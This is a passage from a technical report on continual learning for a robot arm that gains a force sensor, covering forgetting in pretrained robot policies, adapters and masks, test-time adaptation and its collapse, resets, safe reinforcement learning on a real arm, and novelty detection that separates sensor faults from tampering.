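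Freezing the part of a network that handles images and language doesn't prevent forgetting. In these tests, GR00T lost about 75 points without replay, although its vision and language parts were frozen and only the part that generates movements could change. The workbench arm could therefore forget how to pick up cups even if an engineer froze its image processing.

Some of the lost skills were easy to restore. Liu and colleagues retrained π₀'s vision and language part on the previous task after it had learned the next one. The policy returned to its best earlier performance within 6 to 11% of the original number of training steps, while a small policy needed 33 to 187%. Much of what π₀ needed for the task was evidently still in the network, even though the policy could no longer perform it. But the retraining used the task's complete original dataset, and the arm fails at the task until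 someone notices the problem and retrains the policy.

### The limits of these tests

The robot in the LIBERO experiments had the same sensors throughout. Zhu and colleagues raise three further objections to such simulated tests: the tasks are too similar, some may have appeared in the policies' pretraining data, and researchers often calculate the movement scale from all the tasks in advance, which reveals information about future tasks. Their own physical tests avoid much of this and still found that replay works, but their cameras didn't change either.

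Replay may also fail to protect a skill under conditions that the stored recordings don't cover. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the π₀ replay experiment and tested each old task again under the altered conditions of LIBERO-Plus, such as different lighting or a moved camera. The table shows NBT under the original and altered conditions.

| Test suite | Original conditions | Altered conditions |
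|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| LIBERO-Object | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| LIBERO-Goal | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

Success under altered conditions often fell almost to zero after one or two more tasks. Different types of alteration tended to cause failures on the same tasks at the same points in training, which suggests a common cause. Ruiz and colleagues also trained simple linear models to read the position of the gripper or an object from the network's internal signals. Linear models trained on ordinary scenes failed on altered ones, but those trained on altered scenes usually recovered much of the information. The network apparently still represented the scene, but in a form that its later layers could no longer use.

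This result comes from one policy and one training run. If it holds more widely, an arm could pass all its old tests after an update and then fail when the light changes. A possible remedy is to record the old tasks under varied lighting, with the new sensors on the fingers, so that replay covers more lighting conditions. Ruiz and colleagues did not test this.

### Giving each sensor its own parameters

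An engineer can avoid overwriting old parameters by freezing them and adding new ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this cheaply. If W is a matrix of frozen weights with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and r = 16, the update has 32,768 parameters instead of about a million. Removing BA restores the original network exactly.

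*MILE* (Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster, 2026) trains a separate set of LoRA updates, called an expert, for each sensor. Each expert is about 5% of the size of the main network. The system has a record of which sensor produced each image, so it can select the matching expert directly. When the sensor stays the same but conditions change, as in fog or snow, it compares features of the image with a stored average for each condition and picks the closest match. In a test with five kinds of weather and lighting, this method scored 64.1, compared with 64.4 when the system was given the correct condition.

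Masks keep the network at a fixed size and divide its weights among the sensors. In *Modality-Incremental Learning with Disjoint Relevance Mapping Networks for Image-based Semantic Segmentation*, Hegde, Muralidhara and colleagues (2024) give every weight a relevance value between 0 and 1 for the sensor being learned. Training removes weights whose value falls below 0.6 and freezes the rest. The next sensor can use only the weights that are not frozen.

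These separate parameters guarantee that the old version is preserved, but the new version may still perform old tasks badly. If the arm uses a force adapter while picking up a cup, the adapter can spoil the movement even though the original weights are unchanged. The owner would have to switch the adapter off to restore the old behaviour.

### When the sensor itself changes

Both methods come from research on self-driving cars. The network labels each pixel of a street image as road, car, person and so on. Its score measures how much the labelled areas overlap with the correct ones, where 100 is perfect. In *MILE*, the networks learned colour images first, then infrared, then grey. The table shows their scores after all three.

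| Training method | Colour | Infrared | Grey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each sensor | 80.2 | 63.0 | 78.5 | 73.9 |
| One sensor after another, no protection | 78.5 | 6.7 | 78.0 | 54.4 |
| One sensor after another, with EWC | 78.2 | 5.7 | 76.9 | 53.6 |
| Experts trained separately | 78.5 | 60.8 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Experts trained in sequence | 78.5 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 71.2 |
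| All sensors together | 78.6 | 23.6 | 77.2 | 59.8 |

The unprotected network forgot more during training than its final scores show. Its colour score fell from 80.2 to 10.3 after it learned infrared, then recovered when it learned grey images, which look similar to colour ones. EWC kept the colour score at 66.2 during the infrared stage but did not preserve infrared performance through the grey stage. Experts trained separately did slightly better than experts trained in sequence, so learning one sensor did not help the network learn the next.

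Masks protected old sensors well but left fewer weights for each new one. When Hegde and colleagues trained a network on infrared, then grey, then colour, the three took 47.8%, 25.0% and 13.0% of the weights. Each took almost half of the weights that were still free. If that pattern continued, a fourth sensor would get about 7% and a fifth less than 4%.

Hegde and colleagues play down the concern that masks exhaust the network's capacity, because scores changed little over three sensors. Infrared, for example, scored 55.0 when the network learned it first and 54.1 when it learned it last. Muralidhara and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, argue that masks do exhaust it. In their comparison, masks left the grey score 7% below a dedicated network's, while separate experts left it 2% below. The two tests used different base networks, so capacity may not explain the whole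 difference.

### Why the results differ

Pretrained robot policies forgot almost nothing in some experiments, while the driving networks forgot nearly everything. Replay accounts for much of this difference. Without replay, the robot policies also forgot most of their old tasks, and neither driving paper tested replay.

Hegde and colleagues expect replay to fail across sensors because a single network performs poorly on such different images even when trained on all of them together. Their evidence is mixed. On the dataset used in *MILE*, their jointly trained network scored 56.1 on infrared, close to the 59.6 of a dedicated network. On another dataset, joint training scored 34.6 on depth images, compared with 55.3 for a dedicated network. Muralidhara and colleagues got only 23.6 on infrared with joint training, using the same images as the first test but a different network. Joint training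 is roughly equivalent to replay with unlimited storage, so replay across sensors might work well in one network and badly in another.

The sensor data also enters the networks differently. In the driving tests, infrared images replace colour images at the same input, so the same weights have to process images where brightness represents light in one case and heat in the other. The workbench arm keeps its cameras and processes force readings through a separate encoder. The camera images still mean the same thing, which should make forgetting easier to prevent.

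Poor performance may also have causes other than forgetting. *Merge then Realign* (2025) studies language models that gain new kinds of input and attributes part of their decline to misalignment between the shared network and the sensor-specific parts. For instance, a camera encoder might produce the same signals as before, but the shared layers now process them differently. This would fit both π₀'s quick recovery and the readable but unused information that Ruiz and colleagues found.

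The arm also differs from the cars because it needs several senses at once. Choosing only a camera expert or only a force expert would not help it push a peg into a hole. *Multi-Modal Continual Learning via Cross-Modality Adapters and Representation Alignment with Knowledge Preservation* (Chee, Hsu and Lee, 2025) describes adapters that combine information from frozen encoders. After each task, the system freezes any expert used for more than 10% of that task's examples. On a test of recognising events from video and sound, adapters that combined the senses scored 91.9, compared with 88.4 for separate adapters. The system also replayed up to 200 stored examples, and all its sensors were present from the start.

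### When the old recordings are gone

If a manufacturer refuses to share its recordings, or privacy rules require their deletion, the safest choice is to freeze the weights and add a separate force adapter, because this preserves the old policy without old data. EWC is possible only if the manufacturer calculated the Fisher values while it still had the data and supplies them with the policy. Given EWC's results on pretrained policies, few owners would gain much from it.

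Another method trains the updated network to reproduce the old one's outputs, but it failed in the driving tests. The colour score fell to 9.9 after the infrared stage, which was no better than training without protection for old skills.

A system can also store summaries instead of recordings. In *Continual Learning for Multimodal Data Fusion of a Soft Gripper*, Kushawaha and Falotico (2024) taught a program to recognise ten kinds of object, first from camera images and then from two force sensors and two bend sensors on a gripper. For each kind of object, the program stored only the average of the network's internal features and how those features vary together. It reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with about 45% for plain sequential training and 94.7% for training on all the data at once. These summaries are enough for recognising objects, but they do not record the sequence of movements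 needed to pick up an object.

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than imitation learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (Zhu et al., 2026) reports that a pretrained policy can learn tasks in sequence with little forgetting if it trains small adapters on its own attempts. Training this way requires a reliable reward and a safe place to practise, and a workbench may offer neither.

The owner can also make new recordings of the old skills. A computer can log force data while the arm still runs its original policy, and this log can serve as a replay buffer if it includes successful attempts at every old task. Zhu and colleagues needed only a few demonstrations per task, so an afternoon might be enough for a modest set of skills. The arm cannot recover a skill this way after losing it, so the owner has to make the recordings before training the arm with the new sensor.

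### Losing the ability to learn

A network that keeps its old skills can still become worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and the standard reference is a 2024 study by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms, one in which the network can no longer fit its new training data and another in which it fits the data but does poorly on examples it hasn't seen.

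*FIRE* (2026) lists several warning signs, including units that stop responding to any input, internal signals that become less varied and weights that keep growing. Large weights slow learning because a step of fixed size changes them proportionally less. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. Engineers can raise the learning rate again, penalise large departures from the starting weights or partly reset the network. Resetting can erase old skills, so they need the same protection during a reset as during any other update.

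Plasticity loss may be a smaller problem in practice than in many experiments. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that gradual change causes less of it than the abrupt task switches used in most studies. Adding a force sensor is an abrupt change, but an engineer could soften it by raising the share of force recordings in stages. Zhu and colleagues saw no sign of plasticity loss over five tasks, since their policy learned later tasks better than policies trained on those tasks alone. An arm that receives a few updates a year is therefore at less risk than one that learns all day.

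*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) measures a model's ability to learn by how much it improves on new data within a fixed amount of training. The arm's makers could keep one practice task out of all normal training and, after each update, train a copy of the policy on it for the same number of steps. If each copy learned the task less well than the last, the policy would be losing its ability to learn. Comparing how well the policy learns each new task is a poor test, because later tasks may be harder.

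## Learning from live data without labels

A demonstration shows the arm which movement was right. In service, the cameras and force sensors keep producing readings, but nobody labels them with the correct movement, so an agent that keeps learning needs a substitute for labels.

### Signals that can replace labels

| Signal | How the arm could use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next reading | Predict the next force reading and learn from the difference | A stuck sensor is perfectly predictable |
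| Agreement between sensors | Learn to detect the same contacts by camera and by touch | The arm may adjust its use of the working sensor to match the broken one |
| Confidence | Make its answers more certain | A certain answer can be wrong |
| Human corrections | Imitate what a person does after taking over | People may react late, or not be watching |
| Reward | Repeat actions that score well | The score may leave out something the owner cares about |

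Prediction errors and agreement between sensors are cheap because the sensors supply everything needed to calculate them. But neither measures success at the task.

Human corrections show more directly what the owner wants, but they are rare. An arm that treats every uninterrupted movement as approved will also learn from mistakes that nobody saw. Rewards can come more often than corrections. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards for step-by-step progress, so a policy can adjust before an attempt ends.

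### Adapting through confidence

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Many methods build on *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which makes an image classifier more certain of its answers. *Tent* measures uncertainty by entropy, as in the comparison of unknown sensors, but calculates it from the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers. Increasing certainty is reasonable because predictions with lower entropy were right more often in tests on damaged images.

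Tent works on batches of images, for example 64 at a time. It uses the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal x:

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, while γ and β are a learned scale and shift. A classifier normally keeps the μ and σ from its training data. Tent recalculates them from the current batch, which can partly correct for fog that lowers the contrast of every image. After the network classifies the images, Tent changes γ and β slightly to lower the average entropy of the predictions. The new values apply from the next batch. All other parameters stay fixed, so Tent trains less than 1% of the network.

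On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%. Recalculating μ and σ without training γ and β gave 49.9%. Tent can make a poor model worse. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of digits in photographs of house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%.

### How confidence leads to collapse

Suppose a detector on the arm classifies each insertion as "seated" or "jammed". If its confidence in one answer rises from 70% to 90%, the entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.47 bits. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it falls by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong.

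The direction of the update shows how errors grow. Let p be the probability of "seated" and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, which are positive when the detector favours "seated" and negative when it favours "jammed". With entropy in natural units, a training step of size η changes z by

Δz = η z p(1 − p)

The change always has the same sign as z, so each answer moves further in the direction it already leans.

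Answers also affect one another because the same parameters produce them all. In an invented example, the detector classifies six attempts as seated and four as jammed, each with 70% confidence, and training can change only a shift b that is added to every z. The six push b up more strongly than the four push it down, so b rises. This makes the detector less certain about the four, which weakens their downward push. When b reaches 0.85, the net upward push is almost four times as strong as at the start, and the detector soon classifies all ten attempts as seated. Further training brings the entropy close to zero, the best possible score, but the detector can no longer recognise a jam.

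This is model collapse, in which an adapting model gives the same few answers to every input. Wang and colleagues recognised that a model trained on a single prediction could assign all probability to the answer it rated most likely. To prevent this, they use batches with shared parameters, but the example shows that a whole batch can also drift to one answer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, warn that such failures often go unnoticed and propose alarms that need no labels.

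### Slow-moving teachers

Another group of methods uses two copies of the network. The student learns at every step, and the teacher supplies the answers it learns from. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced this approach to test-time adaptation with a method named CoTTA. Its teacher is a running average of the student's weights:

θ_teacher ← m θ_teacher + (1 − m) θ_student

With m at its usual value of 0.999, one bad student update barely changes the teacher. CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of an image and resets a small random share of the student's weights to their original values at each step. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes some later methods that filter out unreliable inputs before updating the teacher.

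Averaging the student's weights into the teacher delays the accumulation of errors but doesn't stop it. If the teacher keeps a fraction m of its weights at each step, the original weights' share after n steps is mⁿ. With m = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from the student, including whatever it learned from the teacher's mistakes.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested long-run adaptation by repeating the ImageNet-C sequence 20 times. A student trained to match a slowly updated teacher averaged 27.3% accuracy over one pass but 7.9% over twenty, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network. With a frozen teacher, the student averaged 31.3% over the twenty passes. The student can do better than its teacher because the two networks receive differently altered versions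 of each image, so the student learns to give consistent answers despite the changes. The frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't get worse over time.

The researchers then tried both kinds of teacher with four established methods, five datasets and two batch sizes. Accuracy was at least one percentage point below the unadapted network's in 21 of 40 cases with slow-moving teachers and in three of 40 with frozen teachers.

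A frozen teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. With batches of 64, CoTTA scored 52.8% over the twenty ImageNet-C passes with its own teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. In a related test, a teacher that updated very slowly (m = 0.9999) did better than the frozen one over 20 passes but much worse over 100. The best choice therefore depends on how long the agent will run, which its owner may not know.

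### Resetting the model

Errors cannot accumulate indefinitely if the model regularly returns to its original weights. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark with streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage gradually replaces another. Each stream's difficulty for the unadapted network stays constant, so changes in difficulty do not hide a decline in an adapting one. All but one of the established methods eventually did worse than no adaptation. The RDumb method, which uses a filtered form of entropy minimisation and resets every 1,000 steps, did best. The table shows average accuracy on CCC.

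| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculating μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent also recalculates μ and σ, so training γ and β lowered its accuracy by almost 39 points on the easy streams. EATA, which penalises movement away from the original weights, was the exception and stayed more accurate than the unadapted network. But when the network was a vision transformer instead, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

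Resets work well here because adaptation is fast. With RDumb's learning rule, accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 1,000 steps therefore causes only a short period of poor performance each time.

A fixed schedule still resets models that are working well. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) found that about 40% of RDumb's resets on the hard streams were harmful. These lowered accuracy by an average of 11.55 points, while the helpful ones raised it by 4.32. After such a drop, the network took 214 batches on average to recover, about a fifth of the time between resets.

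Their own method resets the model when its answers become unusually concentrated. It averages the network's outputs over a batch, converts the result into a probability p̂_c for each class c and calculates

C = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c

C rises towards zero as the answers concentrate on fewer classes. If C exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The further C is above the average, the more layers the method resets. A penalty similar to EWC then pulls important parameters back towards their average values from earlier adaptation.

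Lim and colleagues added adaptive, selective resets to an existing method, ROID. On the hard streams, ROID scored 12.5% alone, 15.4% with a full reset every 1,000 steps and 22.2% with the adaptive, selective resets. On the easy and medium streams, the new method gained less than three points over either alternative. In a smaller test on hard streams, the complete method scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% when resets followed a fixed schedule and 16.0% when every reset was full. About 38% of the adaptive resets were still harmful, but they lowered the score by only 2.5 points on average.

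Other results also favour resets that respond to the model's behaviour. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, used changes in the model's answers to trigger resets and gained two to three points over RDumb on the medium streams. But rankings can change with the benchmark. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, beat RDumb at every reset interval tested, yet PeTTA scored only 6.0% in Lim and colleagues' comparison on the hard CCC streams.

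### What a reset throws away

A full reset discards everything the model has learned since deployment, both errors and useful adjustments. A robot that had adapted to a dim room would have to adapt again after each reset. Selective resets discard changes to the later layers but keep changes to the earlier ones, including any errors. CoTTA's random restoration constantly removes small parts of what the model has learned, whether or not they are useful.

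Keeping what a model learned earlier helps when the same conditions return. Lim and colleagues tested ROID on four kinds of image damage, repeated 20 times. Its accuracy barely changed with periodic full resets, from 35.6% on the first pass to 35.8% on the last, but rose from 35.7% to 43.0% with selective resets and the recovery penalty.

For the workbench arm, a reset should restore the latest tested version that can use force readings. Returning to the original camera-only policy would remove that ability as well as the errors. The software should also wait to reset until the arm has finished its task, because a sudden change of policy could be dangerous while a peg is half inserted.

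### When actions change the next inputs

One wrong movement can make a robot's whole attempt fail, whereas a wrong answer in these image tests doesn't affect the next image. If an insertion required 20 correct decisions, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% per decision would reduce the success rate from 82% to 54%, assuming independent errors and no recovery.

A robot also receives many similar images in a row. At five images a second, a batch of 64 covers only 13 seconds, usually of one task. Sójka and colleagues found that even methods with frozen teachers do worse when similar images arrive together. RDumb resets the model every 1,000 steps, which would take more than three and a half hours at this rate, so there is no obvious reason to use the same interval for the arm. Many policies also output continuous movements, without a simple list of answer probabilities for Tent to sharpen.

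Training on its own predictions can also make a deployed agent worse. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks in which the camera images were damaged partway through. Success rates fell slightly when the models trained on their own current predictions, from 43.9% to 42.9% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 56.8% for GR00T N1.7.

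These policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If the image suddenly blurs, the unused part of the previous plan is still based on the last clear view. The researchers' own method, SALT, trains the policy to produce those remaining movements from the blurred image. This raised success to 53.2% for SmolVLA and 66.0% for GR00T. On a real robot, average task progress rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

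The old plan acts much like a frozen teacher, but it is useful only if it is still right. SALT barely helped when the images were damaged from the start, because there was no plan made from a clear view. It could also mislead the arm if the peg moved just as the image changed. SALT discards its updates after each attempt, which keeps errors from building up but also means the tests don't show how it would behave over months of continuous learning.

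Another risk is that an update can change the robot's actions, and so change the data used to judge the update. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a separate copy of the policy's adjustable part while the existing version controls the robot. Both versions predict features of the next camera images, and the copy takes over only if its predictions are better. On four simulated tasks, one version of the system succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for both immediate updates and no adaptation, and 67.3% for adopting every copy without a check. On a second simulated robot, the gains were smaller and one version of the system lost 0.6 points. Also, a copy that predicts images better may not do the task better.

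A robot can also collect unlabelled data first and learn from it offline, which fits the offline update loop. In *Juno* (2026), a robot arm made 40 attempts under each new condition, adapted offline and then ran with fixed weights. Its success rate rose from 40% to 65% with noisy images and from 55% to 70% under changing light.

The image tests are therefore good evidence that self-training can reinforce its own errors and that short tests can miss this. They are not a reliable guide to how often a robot should reset or how much it will gain from adapting.

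### Safe reinforcement learning on a real arm

Reinforcement learning can improve a policy beyond its demonstrations, but the robot has to try actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a policy in simulation and let it continue learning on a real KUKA arm. The policy receives a reward for doing the task and a cost for unsafe events. Training aims to

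maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b

where V_r and V_c are the expected total reward and cost under policy π, and b is the cost limit. When the cost is clearly above the limit, the algorithm works only on reducing it. When the cost is clearly below, it works only on raising the reward. Near the limit it does both, and if the two goals conflict, it removes the part of each update that works against the other. An EWC penalty also keeps important parameters close to their values after simulation.

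In the first task, the arm used two joints to reach one of four targets and balance there. It incurred a cost if a joint reached a preset rotation limit. The arm practised on one target at a time, making 100 attempts of up to 10 seconds each, for a total of at most 17 minutes per target. During this practice, the researchers reduced the cost limit to 10% of its value in simulation.

Policies that learned only from reward got slightly better at reaching the target, but they overshot it, hit the joint limits and did not recover. With the cost constraint, the arm moved more slowly near the target or avoided approaching it. This kept the average cost within the simulation limit but reduced the gain in reward. Without the EWC penalty, the constrained policy adapted faster but did worse on targets it wasn't practising. Only the policy with both the constraint and the penalty improved on the original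 policy's combined reward and cost across all four targets.

The second task was to grasp a 5-centimetre box without hitting the stand or exceeding the joint limits. Success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the final policy violated neither constraint in the tests. These figures come from only five training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

EWC worked better here than with the large pretrained policies, perhaps because the reaching policy had only about 5,000 parameters. The researchers could also measure the distance to the target, which gave them a clear reward. Their method cannot detect conditions outside the range used for training in simulation.

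The constraint applies to average cost, so a single attempt can still be dangerous. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes this point and adds that a cost is useful only if it captures the physical hazard. Joint angles, for example, don't show whether the arm is pressing on someone's hand. The paper also recommends rechecking cost estimates after an update or a change in the environment, and pausing physical exploration if no safe trial is available.

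An agent can keep its old skills and still become unsafe. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), one variant of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced forgetting and earned more reward but broke the safety limits. Another variant balanced safety with retaining old skills but completed fewer tasks in one environment. *SafeAdapt* (2026) presents a stronger method, which calculates a region of parameter values that provably preserves safety on the original task and keeps all updates inside it. It was the only method in the study to keep perfect safety on that task, but the tests used small grid worlds, and the proof does not cover new tasks.

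The workbench arm could use its new sensor to define a penalty, for example by counting every reading above 20 newtons. But the arm would learn from that penalty only after pressing too hard, so it would still need its separate emergency stop.

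## Choosing which unfamiliar inputs to learn from

Suppose the workbench arm has gripped the same cup at about 5 newtons for weeks, and this morning the sensor on one finger reads 9 newtons. The cup may be full for the first time, which is worth learning about. The sensor may also be wearing out, or someone may have altered its readings before they reached the computer. An arm that learns from every reading will adapt to all three, so it needs to notice unfamiliar readings and then find out what caused them.

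### Why one alarm can have several causes

A novelty detector scores each input by its distance from normal data and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. If normal grips average 5 newtons with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 9 is four standard deviations from the average. That reading gets the same score whether it comes from a full cup, a worn sensor or a false signal, because the score measures only distance from normal data.

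Security researchers also struggle to tell why a sensor reading is unusual. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, reports that most methods for detecting attacks on sensors cannot distinguish an attack from a faulty measurement. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, tried to separate the causes in a simulated oilfield with four wells and 15 instruments. Their system detected every case of tampering, typically within 1.7 hours, but it correctly named the cause in only 42% of those cases at the time of the alarm and 73% six hours later. For worn or faulty sensors, the figure rose only from 74% to 79%.

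The simulation was designed so that some of these cases could not be separated. In it, a slow drift in one worn sensor looks much like a gradual change that an attacker makes to one sensor. Such cases may be easier or harder to separate at real sites, and the system has not yet run on field data.

### How novelty detectors work

The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. If a classifier's most likely answer has a probability of only 40%, the input may be unfamiliar. This check takes almost no computation but, like Tent, requires answer probabilities, which many robot policies don't output.

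A second type measures distance in feature space, meaning the space of the network's internal signals. Let h be the list of signals that an input produces, μ their average over the training data and S their covariance matrix, which records how much each signal varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ))

Suppose the grip forces at a robot's left and right fingers each average 5 newtons with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the fingers squeeze the same object. Readings of 7 and 7 newtons have a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average. Readings of 7 and 3 have a distance of 8.9, even though each force is still 2 newtons from its average, because the two forces almost never differ that much.

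*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to the last layer of a vision-language-action model and combines it with a second detector. The system needs no recordings of failures. On real robots and in simulation, it often detected failures better than methods that require much more computing.

Methods of the third type reconstruct or predict a reading and use the error as the score. A network might predict each force reading from the cameras, the motor currents and the other finger. Errors should be small in familiar situations and larger in new ones, although a sensor stuck at one value can be very easy to predict from its own past readings.

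All these scores measure novelty indirectly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence-based methods wrongly treat uncertainty as novelty, and that feature-based methods wrongly treat distance in feature space as novelty. For example, a peg half hidden by the gripper leaves a classifier unsure even though the sight is familiar, while a new kind of peg may produce the same features as an old one. They find that larger models and more data do not remove these errors. Methods that model the inputs directly also have limitations.

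An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure, so *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses separate predictors for changes in the input and for the risk that the robot will fail its task. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that failure predictors calibrated only on the original conditions may warn too late or not at all when conditions change, and that training them on altered images and instructions makes them more reliable.

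*SoTTA* (2023) points out that most work on novelty detection assumes a fixed model. When the model adapts, the same cup produces different internal signals, so the stored μ and S no longer describe normal inputs. Running the detector on a frozen copy of the network would avoid this problem but would require more computation.

### Why a new sensor has no normal data

The arm's training recordings contain no force readings, so there is no average or covariance to compare new readings with. A detector that uses the old policy's internal signals does not help either, because the policy computes those signals from images alone.

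The owner has to record normal data first. For 12 force and torque values, the Mahalanobis distance requires estimating 12 averages and 78 variances and covariances. The sensors deliver enough readings for this within seconds, but a one-minute recording of the gripper holding one cup covers only one grip. If most of the recordings show the gripper moving through empty air, the detector will flag almost every contact.

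The detector also treats whatever the owner records as normal. If one finger reads 2 newtons too high during the first week, the detector will not flag the error, and it may flag the sensor after someone repairs it.

Even familiar types of sensor need new reference data at a new site. When Aljumaily and colleagues moved their system unchanged to a second simulated site, with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments, it labelled every alarm as an attack. Its performance recovered after they refitted its model of normal behaviour on 60 fault-free episodes from the new site, each 72 hours long, for a total of 180 days of simulated data. A robot arm covers its operating range much faster than an oil well does, but the owner should still expect to collect data over many tasks and temperatures.

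Until then, the arm can use the data sheet's fixed limits and the checks with foam and a known weight. These catch only large errors, so it is too early for the arm to learn automatically from flagged readings.

### How many false alarms to expect

A sensor that takes ten readings a second produces 288,000 readings in an eight-hour shift. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would give 2,880 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. If a person spent half a minute on each, checking one shift's alarms would take 24 hours.

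Most alarms would also be false. If 100 of the readings were truly abnormal and the detector caught them all, only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A person who sees 29 false alarms for every real one will probably stop checking them.

To reduce false alarms, it is better to group neighbouring unusual readings into a single event, and set the threshold by counting false events during normal work, than to raise an alarm after several unusual readings in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every three or four shifts, but a single unusually firm grip lasting two seconds produces 20 unusual readings.

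Aljumaily and colleagues took a similar approach. They scored overlapping six-hour windows, required two suspicious windows in a row before an alarm, and set the threshold on separate normal data, aiming for one false alarm every 20 days. The measured rate was about one every 37 days. The tradeoff was slower detection. The system typically took 7.3 hours to detect a faulty sensor, and it missed 9% of faults within the 72-hour episodes, including a slow drift that never triggered an alarm. An arm can crush a cup in a fraction of a second, so its force limits have to work separately from such a detector.

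### Checks that separate the causes

After an alarm, further evidence can narrow down the cause. The table shows what each check would typically find.

| Check | New situation | Failing sensor | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with other sensors | Several sensors change in a way that makes physical sense | One sensor disagrees with the rest | One sensor disagrees, or several on the same connection change together |
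| Apply a known weight | Correct reading | Wrong reading, unless the fault comes and goes | Wrong reading, unless the tampering stops during the test |
| Wait | The change returns with the same object or task | The error stays, grows or comes and goes with movement | Any pattern is possible |
| Ask a person | The person sees the new object | The person finds wear or a loose cable | The person finds an unexplained change in software or access |

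Comparing a sensor with others is the most useful check a computer can run by itself. If a gripper's finger sensor reads 9 newtons while the camera shows an empty gripper and the motor current is low, the finger sensor is probably wrong. In the oilfield simulation, the system checked twelve physical relations, such as whether the flows from the four wells added up to the total. Its score for identifying causes, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 with these checks and 0.58 with raw signals alone. Checks from a model trained to predict each instrument's reading from the others gave a score of 0.77, and adding that model to the physical relations brought no measurable benefit.

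This method can miss coordinated changes to several sensors. When a simulated attacker changed seven sensors but kept them nearly consistent with one another, the system detected a problem in 45% of episodes but identified an attack in only 2%. The method also requires at least one unaltered sensor for comparison, and Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that their weather station was trustworthy.

Checking a sensor with a known weight, such as the 100 grams used to check the units, doesn't depend on the other sensors. Applying the weight at irregular times makes the correct response harder to fake. But the arm has to stop work for the test, and a light weight may not reveal a fault that appears only under heavy loads.

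Waiting helps with temporary faults. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* gives the example of a satellite positioning receiver that reports wrong locations inside a tunnel and recovers outside. Waiting does not help with a permanent fault, such as a cut wire. An attacker could also imitate a temporary fault, and waiting would then let the attack continue.

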